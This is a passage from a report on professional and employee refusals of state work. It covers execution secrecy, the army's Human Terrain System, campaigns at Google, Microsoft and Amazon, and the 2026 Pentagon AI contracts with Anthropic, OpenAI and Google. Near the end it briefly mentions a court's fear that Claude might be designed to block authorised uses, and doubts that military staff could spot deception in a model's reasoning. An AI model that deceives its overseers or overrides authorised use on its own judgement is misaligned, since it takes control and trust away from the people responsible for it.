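Amnesty International USA, which campaigns against the death penalty, welcomed a rule with real consequences but expected it to have little effect, because a state could drop its anaesthesiologists or rewrite its procedure. This was roughly right, as states have gone on executing people with whatever staff they can find. In May 2026, staff in Tennessee punctured Tony Carruthers at least a dozen times without managing to place a line. A doctor who had not done the procedure for more than ten years then tried to insert one in his chest, and officials called off the execution. After an hour of failed attempts to inject a prisoner in 2024, Idaho made the firing squad its main method from July 2026 and set out to recruit six police officers as shooters.

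The medical profession's refusal presumably leaves states with less skilled staff, but nobody has compared executions before and after the 2010 rule in a way that would show whether the refusal caused these failures.

### How refusal led to more secrecy

A professional body can punish only members it can identify, so a state can get around a ban on taking part in its programmes by hiding participants' names. Several states passed laws to keep medical staff at executions anonymous. Anonymity can also hide incompetence. Doerhoff, a doctor who took part in Missouri's executions, had lost his privileges at two hospitals and admitted giving some prisoners less sedative than the state's guidelines required, which he attributed to dyslexia. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch published his name, and a federal judge barred him from the state's executions.

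States then extended secrecy from execution staff to drug suppliers. As execution drugs became scarce, Missouri officials decided in autumn 2013 that the pharmacies making them were part of the "execution team", so that a law written to protect executioners would also cover the pharmacies, according to Davidson and Barajas. All 17 states that executed prisoners between January 2011 and August 2018 kept some details secret, according to KFF Health News' *States Try to Obscure Execution Details as Drugmakers Hinder Lethal Injection*. By 2026 every state that still actively used the death penalty had a secrecy law, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *States Continue to Push for Execution Secrecy Amid Legal Challenges* (2026).

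South Carolina is the clearest case of secrecy undoing a refusal to contribute to executions. In 2023, after more than a decade without an execution, the state made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to disclose identifying information about anyone who contributes to one. It was then able to buy the drugs, and it resumed executions in September 2024. The state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, which is suing over the law, complains that "would-be whistleblowers and conscientious objectors have been scared silent". Even if, as the state's lawyer replied, the law punishes only members of the execution team who leak and not those who publish what they receive, it would still cover the people who know most.

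South Carolina mainly overcame the refusal of drug suppliers. Backers of the secrecy laws say they protect suppliers and medical professionals, and most states passed them when drug shortages and the anaesthesiologists' rule were recent. The doctors' refusal is therefore one of several causes of the secrecy, and there is no good way to tell how much it contributed. Still, the doctors had not asked for any disclosure, and the public now knows less about who carries out executions, and how well, than it would if the same people could work openly.

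### Anthropologists and the Human Terrain System

The US Army created the Human Terrain System in 2006 to place social scientists with combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan, where they advised commanders about the local population. The American Anthropological Association already had a commission studying work for the security agencies. According to the association, the commission's final report in late 2007 neither endorsed nor opposed such work in general.

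On 31 October the executive board of the American Anthropological Association (2007) published a statement disapproving of the army's programme. The board concluded that the work would probably lead anthropologists to breach the association's code of ethics, which requires them to do no harm to the people they study, and that it endangered other anthropologists. *Anthro vs. the Army* (2007), a post from the Washington think tank CNAS, dismissed the statement as opposition to the Iraq War rather than serious thought about scholars and the military.

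A later commission concluded more firmly that the programme was no longer a "legitimate professional exercise of anthropology", Inside Higher Ed reported. One problem was that a villager surrounded by armed soldiers cannot freely consent to an interview.

None of this was backed by a penalty. Anthropologists don't need a licence to practise, and the army could hire other social scientists. In the years after the statement, the programme grew to more than 30 teams and an annual budget of over $150 million, according to CounterPunch's *The Rise and Fall of the Human Terrain System* (2015). The programme had cost at least $726 million when the army closed it in autumn 2014.

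The army said it closed the programme because commanders in Afghanistan no longer needed the advice as the American combat mission there ended. *Army Kills Controversial Social Science Program* (Vanden Brook, 2015) also reports that the programme had suffered from fraud and from racial and sexual harassment. CounterPunch's *Remaking the Human Terrain* (2015) lists anthropologists' bitter opposition alongside taxpayers' anger at the cost and complaints from officers who wanted the money for other things. The opposition may have made the programme worse by keeping good candidates away, but seven years of growth and spending are strong evidence that the opposition did not cause the closure. The army did not announce the closure, which became widely known in mid-2015 after an anthropologist who had long criticised the programme noticed that its website was out of date and nobody answered its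 telephone.

### Could a computing society do the same?

The psychologists' and anaesthesiologists' rules had some force because three conditions held: the state or a court wanted someone with a credential; the rule named an act that everyone could recognise, such as sitting in on an interrogation or monitoring a prisoner's sedation; and someone could revoke the credential. In the anthropologists' case, at most the second condition held.

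Anyone an employer will hire may train an AI model or install one for an army without a licence. The only credential commonly required for military work is a security clearance, which the state controls. The anaesthesiologists' example suggests that a credential can give a profession leverage even if it does not matter to the state, provided that members depend on it for the rest of their working lives. The nearest equivalent in AI may be the right to publish at the main conferences, which could in principle turn away authors who work on certain contracts. But researchers at companies can do well without publishing, so they depend on conferences much less than anaesthesiologists depend on hospitals.

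The rule would also be difficult to define, because work on a general-purpose model serves both military and civilian customers. The psychologists avoided a similar difficulty by defining the forbidden work according to customer and place, and a computing society could copy them by barring members from adapting or installing models for classified networks. Such a rule would be clear, but it would cover the replaceable engineers who install models and not the leading researchers who improve them.

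Learned societies in computing have few ways to punish anyone. The largest, the Association for Computing Machinery, has a code of ethics that tells members to avoid harm, and it can expel those who break it. Employers do not generally ask whether an engineer is a member, so expulsion would have little effect on a career. Smaller bodies have struggled even to issue statements, like the AI ethics association that never issued its proposed statement supporting Anthropic in February 2026. A society with real powers would also attract attention from those it might restrain. Many of its members would work for the Pentagon's suppliers, and the psychologists' association was most accommodating when its members' jobs and status were at stake.

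The *Morales* case points to another route. The two anaesthesiologists mattered because a judge had ruled that the state could not use an unqualified person. If a court or legislature required independent, qualified assessors to approve a military AI system before anyone used it, the state could not replace them with unqualified people, and their refusal could hold the system up. This would first require a recognised qualification, and a law that the government could not easily rewrite. The assessors' names would probably have to be public as well, since a state that could hide them could choose people whom no professional body could question.

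## Case reports from 2018 to 2025: petitions and refusals at technology companies

The Google employees who campaigned against Project Maven in 2018 had no professional body that could discipline colleagues for working on it. They also started late. Google had joined the project as a subcontractor in September 2017, but most staff learned of it early the next year, when an employee wrote about it without permission on the company's internal social network, according to Kowitt's *Inside Google’s Civil War* (2019).

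At the time, Google employees could read nearly all of the company's internal documents. Activists searched them for evidence of military work and passed on what they found, as Gallagher and Bergen report in *With Transparency Declining at Google, Internal Conflict Is on the Rise* (2019). Staff therefore first learned about Maven without having to bargain for the information. The public learned of it in March 2018 from Gizmodo, a technology news site, according to Gray's *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (2018).

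The contract was worth $9 million. Google's cloud executives expected it to grow to more than $250 million and hoped it would help them win larger defence deals, according to Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018).

### How staff fought Project Maven

Several senior engineers objected privately before most of their colleagues knew about the project. Once the news spread, a group of employees wrote to Pichai asking him to cancel the contract. Early reports gave the letter 3,000 signatures, but Kowitt puts the final number at nearly 5,000, about 6 per cent of the workforce. Managers held three town-hall meetings and argued that Maven was defensive. The organisers made sure somebody asked about Maven at every weekly all-staff meeting, and they kept count of the resignations. A few employees refused to interview job applicants, and Firstpost reported at least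 13 resignations.

A much smaller group may have mattered more. To compete for secret government work, Google needed an "air gap" between classified machines and other networks. The influential software engineers it asked to build one refused, and colleagues called them the Group of Nine. According to Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, Google did not want to alienate these engineers or bypass them, but without an air gap it would be at a serious disadvantage against Amazon and Microsoft. A few people had withheld labour that Google needed to compete for this work. They delayed the company but did not stop it, and by 2024 it had an air-gapped cloud that the US government had approved for secret and top-secret data.

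On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew its Maven contract with the Pentagon when it ended in March 2019. Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) quotes her as promising "no follow-on to Maven". Google kept working on the contract until it ended, so the Pentagon received what it had already ordered.

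Journalists mostly credited the staff. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, wrote that Google hoped to head off a rebellion, and Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, also described the decision as a response to internal protest. Pichai played the protest down later that year, saying "We don't run the company by referendum" and adding that he had listened to the people who were actually building AI. His account gives little credit to the thousands who signed the letter, but it fits the view that a company listens to specialists it cannot easily replace.

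Other causes probably helped, including the bad publicity. Google was also giving up a small contract, although it had hoped for much more.

The Pentagon had other suppliers from the start. Clarifai, a New York start-up, also worked on Maven, and one of its employees, Liz O'Sullivan, resigned in January 2019 because the company's technology might end up in autonomous weapons. Palantir then took over Google's part. According to Lovely, the Pentagon later used Anthropic's Claude on classified networks through Maven. Nobody outside the programme has shown how much time the Pentagon lost when Google left.

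### The principles and the cloud bid

Google published its *AI Principles* on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. Staff had asked for a ban on all warfare technology, but the principles ruled out only weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, along with surveillance that violated international norms. Executives had always described Maven as non-offensive, so they could have argued that the principles allowed a similar project. Pichai said the same day that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

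Google kept sole control over how the principles were applied. In spring 2019 it announced an outside advisory council on AI ethics, then disbanded it little more than a week later, after employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The employees got what they demanded, but Google did not replace the council with another outside body.

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. The staff campaign had produced the principles, and the Group of Nine may have contributed to the lack of certifications by refusing to build technology that classified work requires.

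But Bloomberg reported that Google had been unlikely to win JEDI even before the protests, because it had less experience than its rivals with the older systems that large agencies use. The protests reduced its chances further, since a senior defence official had called the dispute inside Google "baggage". Google may therefore have acted on its principles by leaving a contest it expected to lose.

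The Pentagon awarded its JEDI cloud contract to Microsoft in 2019, cancelled it in 2021 after a long legal fight with Amazon, and in December 2022 divided the successor contract among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. By then Google had been out of the Pentagon's main cloud programme for about four years. Google's absence seems to have done the Pentagon little harm, since the lawsuit did far more to delay the programme.

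### How the gains at Google wore away

Google's staff first lost the internal openness that had made the Maven campaign possible. In August 2019 the company published rules discouraging political debate at work, and it began hiring moderators and building a tool for reporting colleagues' posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Doesn’t Want Staff Debating Politics at Work Anymore* (2019). That November its top lawyer, Kent Walker, defended limiting access to documents on a "need-to-know" basis, arguing that a company of more than 100,000 people could not give everyone the full context of every decision.

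Google dismissed four engineers in the same month. In a memo to staff, reproduced in South China Morning Post's *Google fires four employees, including staffer tied to protests*, the company accused them of "systematic searches" of colleagues' work and said details had reached outsiders. The engineers had been campaigning against Google's work for US Customs and Border Protection and denied breaking the rules. One of them, Rebecca Rivers, said she had only typed the abbreviations for the agency and for Google's cloud service into the company's internal website. Some of their colleagues became afraid to open other teams' documents, though Google called that fear unfounded.

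Gallagher and Bergen report that executives restricted access partly to take tools away from activists. But cloud customers expect a supplier to keep their business confidential, so Google would probably have become more secretive even without any protest. Selling to governments gives an employer a reason to tell its own staff less, which matters for researchers who want transparency about government work.

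Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, justified the change by citing a "global competition" for AI leadership, according to Fortune (2025). Hassabis told Time magazine that he no longer took it for granted that democratic values would win. Google replaced its list of applications it would not pursue with a promise of "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported. The pledge had lasted six years and eight months, during which Google had taken on a large contract with the Israeli government.

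### A boycott of a Korean university

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened an AI research centre with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. The centre's planned work included command systems, undersea drones and technology for tracking objects. In April about 50 AI and robotics researchers abroad, organised by the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh, announced that they would stop collaborating with any part of KAIST. They wanted KAIST's president to promise that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

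The president gave that assurance almost immediately, and the signers called off the boycott within days. Belfield calls the assurance a clarification, which may be right, because KAIST said it had never intended to build such weapons. If so, the researchers won a promise that did not require the university to change its plans. They could still have harmed the university by refusing to work with it, since a research university depends on foreign colleagues for joint projects, visits and reputation. KAIST could not replace those colleagues as easily as the Pentagon replaced Google.

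The centre stayed open, and Hanwha remained its partner. The signers had no right to inspect the centre's work, so they could check KAIST's assurance only against what KAIST and Hanwha chose to publish. No public evidence shows that KAIST broke that assurance.

### Microsoft and the army headsets

Microsoft won a $479 million contract in November 2018 to adapt its HoloLens augmented-reality headset for American soldiers. In February 2019 about 50 employees signed a letter demanding that Microsoft cancel the contract, stop developing weapons and appoint an independent ethics board with power to enforce that policy. They complained that engineers who had thought they were making a tool for architects and surgeons were now helping people kill. The board would have given outsiders some view of the company's military work.

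Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect them. The company had already said that employees who objected to defence work could ask to move to other teams. This accommodated their objections but did not change the contract. Microsoft probably had little trouble finding other people, since many AI professionals surveyed by Aiken and colleagues were willing to work on a similar project.

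In 2021 the army agreed to a production deal with Microsoft for the headsets, worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. Soldiers who tested them reported headaches, nausea and eyestrain, and Congress cut the money to buy them. Microsoft handed the programme to Anduril, a defence technology company, in 2025. The product's faults are enough to explain the change, and there is no sign that the employees' letter contributed to it.

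### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. That October, employees of both companies published an anonymous letter in the Guardian calling on their employers to withdraw. They said they represented more than 90 workers at Google and more than 300 at Amazon, and that they had withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Google has maintained that the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work.

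In April 2024 employees staged sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Google called the police and dismissed about 50 people, according to Lovely. Google accused them of disrupting work, but some said they had only watched. The campaign did not end or limit the contract.

DeepMind staff tried a narrower approach the next month. Nearly 200 of them signed an internal letter asking managers to investigate whether armed forces were using Google's cloud services, to cut off any that were, and to create a body to prevent such use in future. This was partly a demand for disclosure. Time reported in August that the signers had received no meaningful response.

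Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, attributes the lack of recent successes partly to retaliation and to contract clauses that stop companies from cancelling under pressure from their workers. Nimbus is the main example. In October 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that the contract prevents Google and Amazon from cutting off Israeli agencies even if those agencies breach the companies' terms of service. With such a clause, the customer had reduced employees' leverage before the protests began, because managers they persuaded would face a lawsuit if they acted.

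### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft employees were protesting over Israel at the same time, under the name No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service). In 2025 Microsoft dismissed several of them, including Joe Lopez, an engineer who had interrupted a speech by Nadella. In May the company said a review had found no evidence to date that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

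On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and the same Israeli outlets reported that the army's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure servers in Europe. Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate. Later that month protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company dismissed more of them. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

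Smith thanked the Guardian but gave the protesters no credit. He explained that, because of its privacy commitments to customers, Microsoft had not read the unit's data, and that the newspaper's sources had information the company could not get. The investigators examined Microsoft's own records, including accounts and internal messages. The organisers said their campaign had forced the decision, which they considered far too small because most of Microsoft's business with the Israeli military continued.

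The timing suggests that the news report was the immediate cause. Microsoft ordered its new review within days of the article, after more than a year of protests had produced no such result. But the journalists had relied partly on people inside Microsoft and on leaked company documents. Employees therefore probably influenced the outcome more by giving information to reporters than by threatening to withhold their work.

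Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, and unlike Google and Amazon under Nimbus, the company was apparently free to enforce that ban. It acted only after outsiders had shown how the customer was using the product.

The unit seems to have found an alternative quickly. According to the Guardian, it had moved the data off Microsoft's European servers within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

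### Collections of cases

The campaigns people remember are a poor guide to how often campaigns succeed. Two studies have tried to cover a wider range of campaigns using newspaper reports.

Boag and colleagues used the Collective Action in Tech archive, whose founders include former technology workers and a sociologist. The founders searched mostly English-language news for articles with words such as "employee" near words such as "petition" or "strike". Boag's team took the 139 entries up to 2021 tagged "ethics", split those that described more than one action, and sorted the resulting 150 actions using the political scientist Gene Sharp's list of nonviolent methods. Nearly half (73) were letters and petitions, which require the least from participants, while 13 were assemblies and 11 were protest strikes.

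The researchers did not record how many of the 150 succeeded. They described three successes in detail, which were the campaigns against Maven and against selling facial recognition to the police, and a 2016 pledge by 2,843 technology workers not to help build a registry of Muslims. It is hard to credit the pledge with stopping the registry, because the Trump administration might have dropped the idea anyway.

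In the facial-recognition case, many people besides employees contributed to the result that employees wanted. In June 2018, 500 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling its Rekognition system to the police. Academic researchers had already found that such systems worked less well on women and people with dark skin, and civil-rights groups were also campaigning. Amazon suspended police use only in June 2020, after the police murder of George Floyd had led to mass protests. The suspension was for a year, and Amazon later extended it indefinitely. Boag and colleagues credit years of scholarship and activism with making suspension the safe choice. Police forces could still buy facial recognition from specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI.

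Abdalla looked only at Google and Microsoft but counted actions by individuals as well as groups. A search of American newspapers up to March 2025 produced 11,859 articles. Two people sorted them and found 154 relevant articles, which described 153 actions. These included 33 anonymous leaks, 33 quiet internal protests such as petitions, and 25 lawsuits. Pay, benefits and employment status prompted 43 actions, Palestine 15 and other military issues 7. The 22 actions over Palestine and other military issues are too few to give a useful success rate.

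This study did not record results either. In it, current and former employees who had taken part in such actions compared tactics. They thought resigning in public protest had far more impact than resigning quietly, and rated quiet internal protests below average. These are activists' opinions about what works, and only five people completed the full exercise.

Newspapers also miss a great deal. Only about 40 per cent of the actions overlapped between Abdalla's collection and the Collective Action in Tech archive, although both drew on news reports. The number of reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell. Companies may have frightened their staff, or editors may have lost interest, and the counts are not enough to tell which. The archive is now less useful for recent years, since Civic Tech Field Guide's *Collective Action in Tech Archive* (2022) marks it as discontinued, with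 506 entries.

Quiet departures are the largest gap in the record. Only 9 of the 153 actions Abdalla lists were resignations in protest. Yet in a small British survey from 2019, which Belfield cites, 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society. Newspapers also rarely learn of a manager who drops a bid after a private complaint. They probably over-report public failures as well as famous successes, so it is unclear whether their coverage makes employees look stronger or weaker than they are.

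Overall judgements of these campaigns rest mainly on the experience of people who study them. Emily Mazo, a researcher at Columbia University, told Tech Policy Press that technology workers who protested on social issues had mostly faced retaliation or been ignored. Most of the cases since 2018 fit this description.

Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that protest over social issues at a company made action over pay and conditions there more likely six months to a year later. They argue that protesters come to trust each other and distrust their managers. Many of the 44 organisers interviewed for *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) named Maven or the Nimbus protests as an inspiration, but worried about retaliation. One data worker felt powerless after realising that data they had labelled might have helped to train weapons. A campaign that wins no limits on a military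 contract can still help to build the organisation needed for a later campaign, though an employer can break up that organisation by dismissing its leaders.

### Demands and results compared

| Campaign | Demand | Result | How long it lasted | Did the work move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract | Google did not renew it | Google's withdrawal held | Yes, to Palantir |
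| Google weapons policy, 2018 | An enforced ban on building warfare technology | A narrower pledge that Google applied itself | Six years and eight months | Not applicable |
| Group of Nine, 2018 | Engineers refused to build an air gap | Delay to Google's secret work | Until 2024 at the latest | Google built the air gap without them |
| KAIST, 2018 | No autonomous weapons without human control | A public assurance within days | No known breach, but no outside checks | None known |
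| Microsoft headsets, 2019 | Cancel the contract, stop weapons work, create an ethics board | None | Not applicable | Anduril took over in 2025, for other reasons |
| Amazon facial recognition, 2018–21 | Stop selling to the police | A one-year ban in 2020 | Amazon extended it indefinitely in 2021 | Police could use other suppliers |
| Project Nimbus, 2021–24 | Withdraw from the contract | None, and about 50 dismissals at Google | Not applicable | No need |
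| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | End all work for the Israeli military | Microsoft disabled some services to one unit | From September 2025 | The unit reportedly planned to use Amazon |

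## Case reports from 2026: contracts for AI on classified networks

Microsoft could cut off services to an Israeli army unit in 2025 because its standard terms banned mass surveillance of civilians. In January 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove such terms from its own AI contracts. In a strategy memo of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July.

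Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that Google and xAI had already accepted an "all lawful use" clause and had removed some restrictions built into their models. OpenAI accepted the clause in February, when it announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, after months of considering whether its employees would tolerate this. It gave the military the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with the usual refusals. Employees can evidently slow a company down without signing anything, if managers expect opposition. But some OpenAI staff wanted the deal because they did not want xAI's chatbot, Grok, to gain an advantage.

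### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had more at stake because its Claude models already ran on classified networks. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

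Amodei refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can now combine them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was practical. He thought they might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

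The Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a security risk and the other treated it as essential to national security. He also offered to keep the models available while the Pentagon moved to another supplier.

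President Trump responded on social media that "WE will decide the fate of our Country", according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026). Hegseth formalised the supply-chain-risk designation on 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

According to Turner, Hegseth first claimed that military contractors must stop using Claude altogether, which would have threatened Anthropic's sales to large companies. The official letter was much narrower. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Turner thinks Hegseth's original claim still did damage, because it left businesses unsure whether the government would punish them for buying from Anthropic.

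The refusal also brought Anthropic customers. In the days after OpenAI announced its deal for classified networks, people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the usual rate, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States for a while, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. A company that sells mainly to the public may therefore lose less than a military contract is worth by refusing it.

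Albergotti reported that the refusal was popular with Anthropic's employees, but nobody has reported that they forced the company's leaders to refuse. The dispute therefore provides almost no evidence about what workers can win from an employer.

### The lawsuits

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the government had relied on two different procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, called the decision "a disgrace".

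The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military AI purchases during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The United States was then fighting Iran.

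Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also thought the government had not acted as if it really feared that the company would sabotage its software.

The appeals court came close to the opposite view on 25 September, when it upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent uses the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive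 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks they will probably agree to rehear it, because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings by smaller panels since 2018.

Nobody in either case disputes that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but the judges disagree about whether it may also label a company a danger for insisting on limits. Until the courts settle this, a company that insists on limits may wait more than six months for a court to help it, and may get no help at all.

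The Pentagon also took a long time to replace Claude. The 180 days ran out on 2 September. On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials still expected to need the rest of the month to finish the move, even though they had fast-tracked it. The Pentagon already had several willing suppliers, so most of that time must have gone on technical and administrative work. Whether military operations suffered in the meantime is not public.

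### OpenAI's contract and its revision

OpenAI reached its classified agreement on the evening of Anthropic's deadline. The next day it published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines". These prohibited using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

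OpenAI's contract permitted "all lawful purposes", and the company relied partly on technical arrangements to enforce its red lines. The models would run only in the cloud, OpenAI would operate its own safety filters, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work alongside the government. The company argued that a cloud model could not power a fully autonomous weapon because the weapon would need to carry the model. This is reasonable for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a drone that is connected.

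Critics pointed out that the contract barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and that the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI answered that the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood at the time, so later changes would not loosen it. The published clause gives a date for one Pentagon directive, on testing autonomous systems, but not for the policy that determines when a human must be in control. In Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, readers with knowledge of national security law concluded that existing rules had wide loopholes and that the Pentagon could rewrite many of those rules whenever it liked.

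The surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the government could still buy huge amounts of personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, because no law forbids this.

Altman later apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and on 2 March OpenAI announced new wording. The amended contract bans deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, which closes the gap Jain had described. The ban still covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, a limit that a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called "the get out of jail free card" in an interview with The Intercept (2026).

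OpenAI also announced that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman said the Pentagon had "affirmed" this. Neither of the two new clauses OpenAI published contains this requirement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the army, told The Intercept that he did not believe it was anywhere in the contract, though he helped found a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

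The Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI days after punishing Anthropic for demanding them, partly because OpenAI had written its limits largely as restatements of existing law, which left the government to decide what was lawful. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, so a ban barely constrained it. Personal hostility probably mattered too. A senior Pentagon official told Axios that the problem with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei was that "with him, it's ideological".

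### Google's contract and the May agreements

Google signed its classified agreement on 27 April. The company has not released the contract, so its published terms come from press reports. The agreement states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers read this wording as an aspiration that does not bind the Pentagon.

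Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. He also thought that if a built-in safeguard stopped the government from doing something lawful, Google would have to remove it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that unpublished sections might undermine the rest.

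| Term | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract, as amended | Google's contract, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | National security work with two exceptions | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance | No deliberate surveillance of Americans, even with purchased data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous, for now | Not where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
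| Safety filters | Safeguards for the two exceptions stay | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google must help adjust them on request |
| If the customer goes too far | Not known | OpenAI may end the contract | Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions |

The Pentagon's agreements of 1 May covered Google, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection, an AI start-up. Michael said the companies supported the armed forces "for all lawful use cases". Most of these agreements are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any other company obtained a limit like OpenAI's.

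Google's managers reassured staff that the company was only providing "API access" to its commercial models, meaning the customer's software sends requests to Gemini and gets answers. Turner thought this was misleading, because Google can check civilian requests against its rules but probably not requests on a classified network. He also doubted that the military would have anyone trained to check the model's written reasoning for signs of deception.

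The Intercept obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages of records with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. According to Biddle, they show that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all agreed in July 2025 to build prototypes for uses including warfighting and intelligence, and to exchange information with the Pentagon. Anthropic was therefore developing military tools before its dispute, and it never objected to military work as such.

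In one released document, the Pentagon asks for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept (2026) that this was an early draft and that the Pentagon had agreed to drop the wording. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. Only the complete signed contract could show whether the final terms include the wording.

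### What staff did

The joint letter by Google and OpenAI employees urged both companies to refuse to let the government use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. OpenAI's red lines cover both uses, but the company had its own reasons to adopt them. Google's contract has no binding restriction on either use.

The employees of the two companies who backed Anthropic in court filed their brief on 9 March, hours after it sued. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that blacklisting Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, organised the brief, and Turner recruited eight of the 18 signers from Google DeepMind. He also sent Google's lawyers several memos urging the company to file its own brief. He warned that if Google let the threat against Anthropic stand, the government could use it against Google in every later negotiation.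 Google did not file one, but Microsoft did. Anthropic (2026) listed OpenAI employees among its supporters in its appeal brief.

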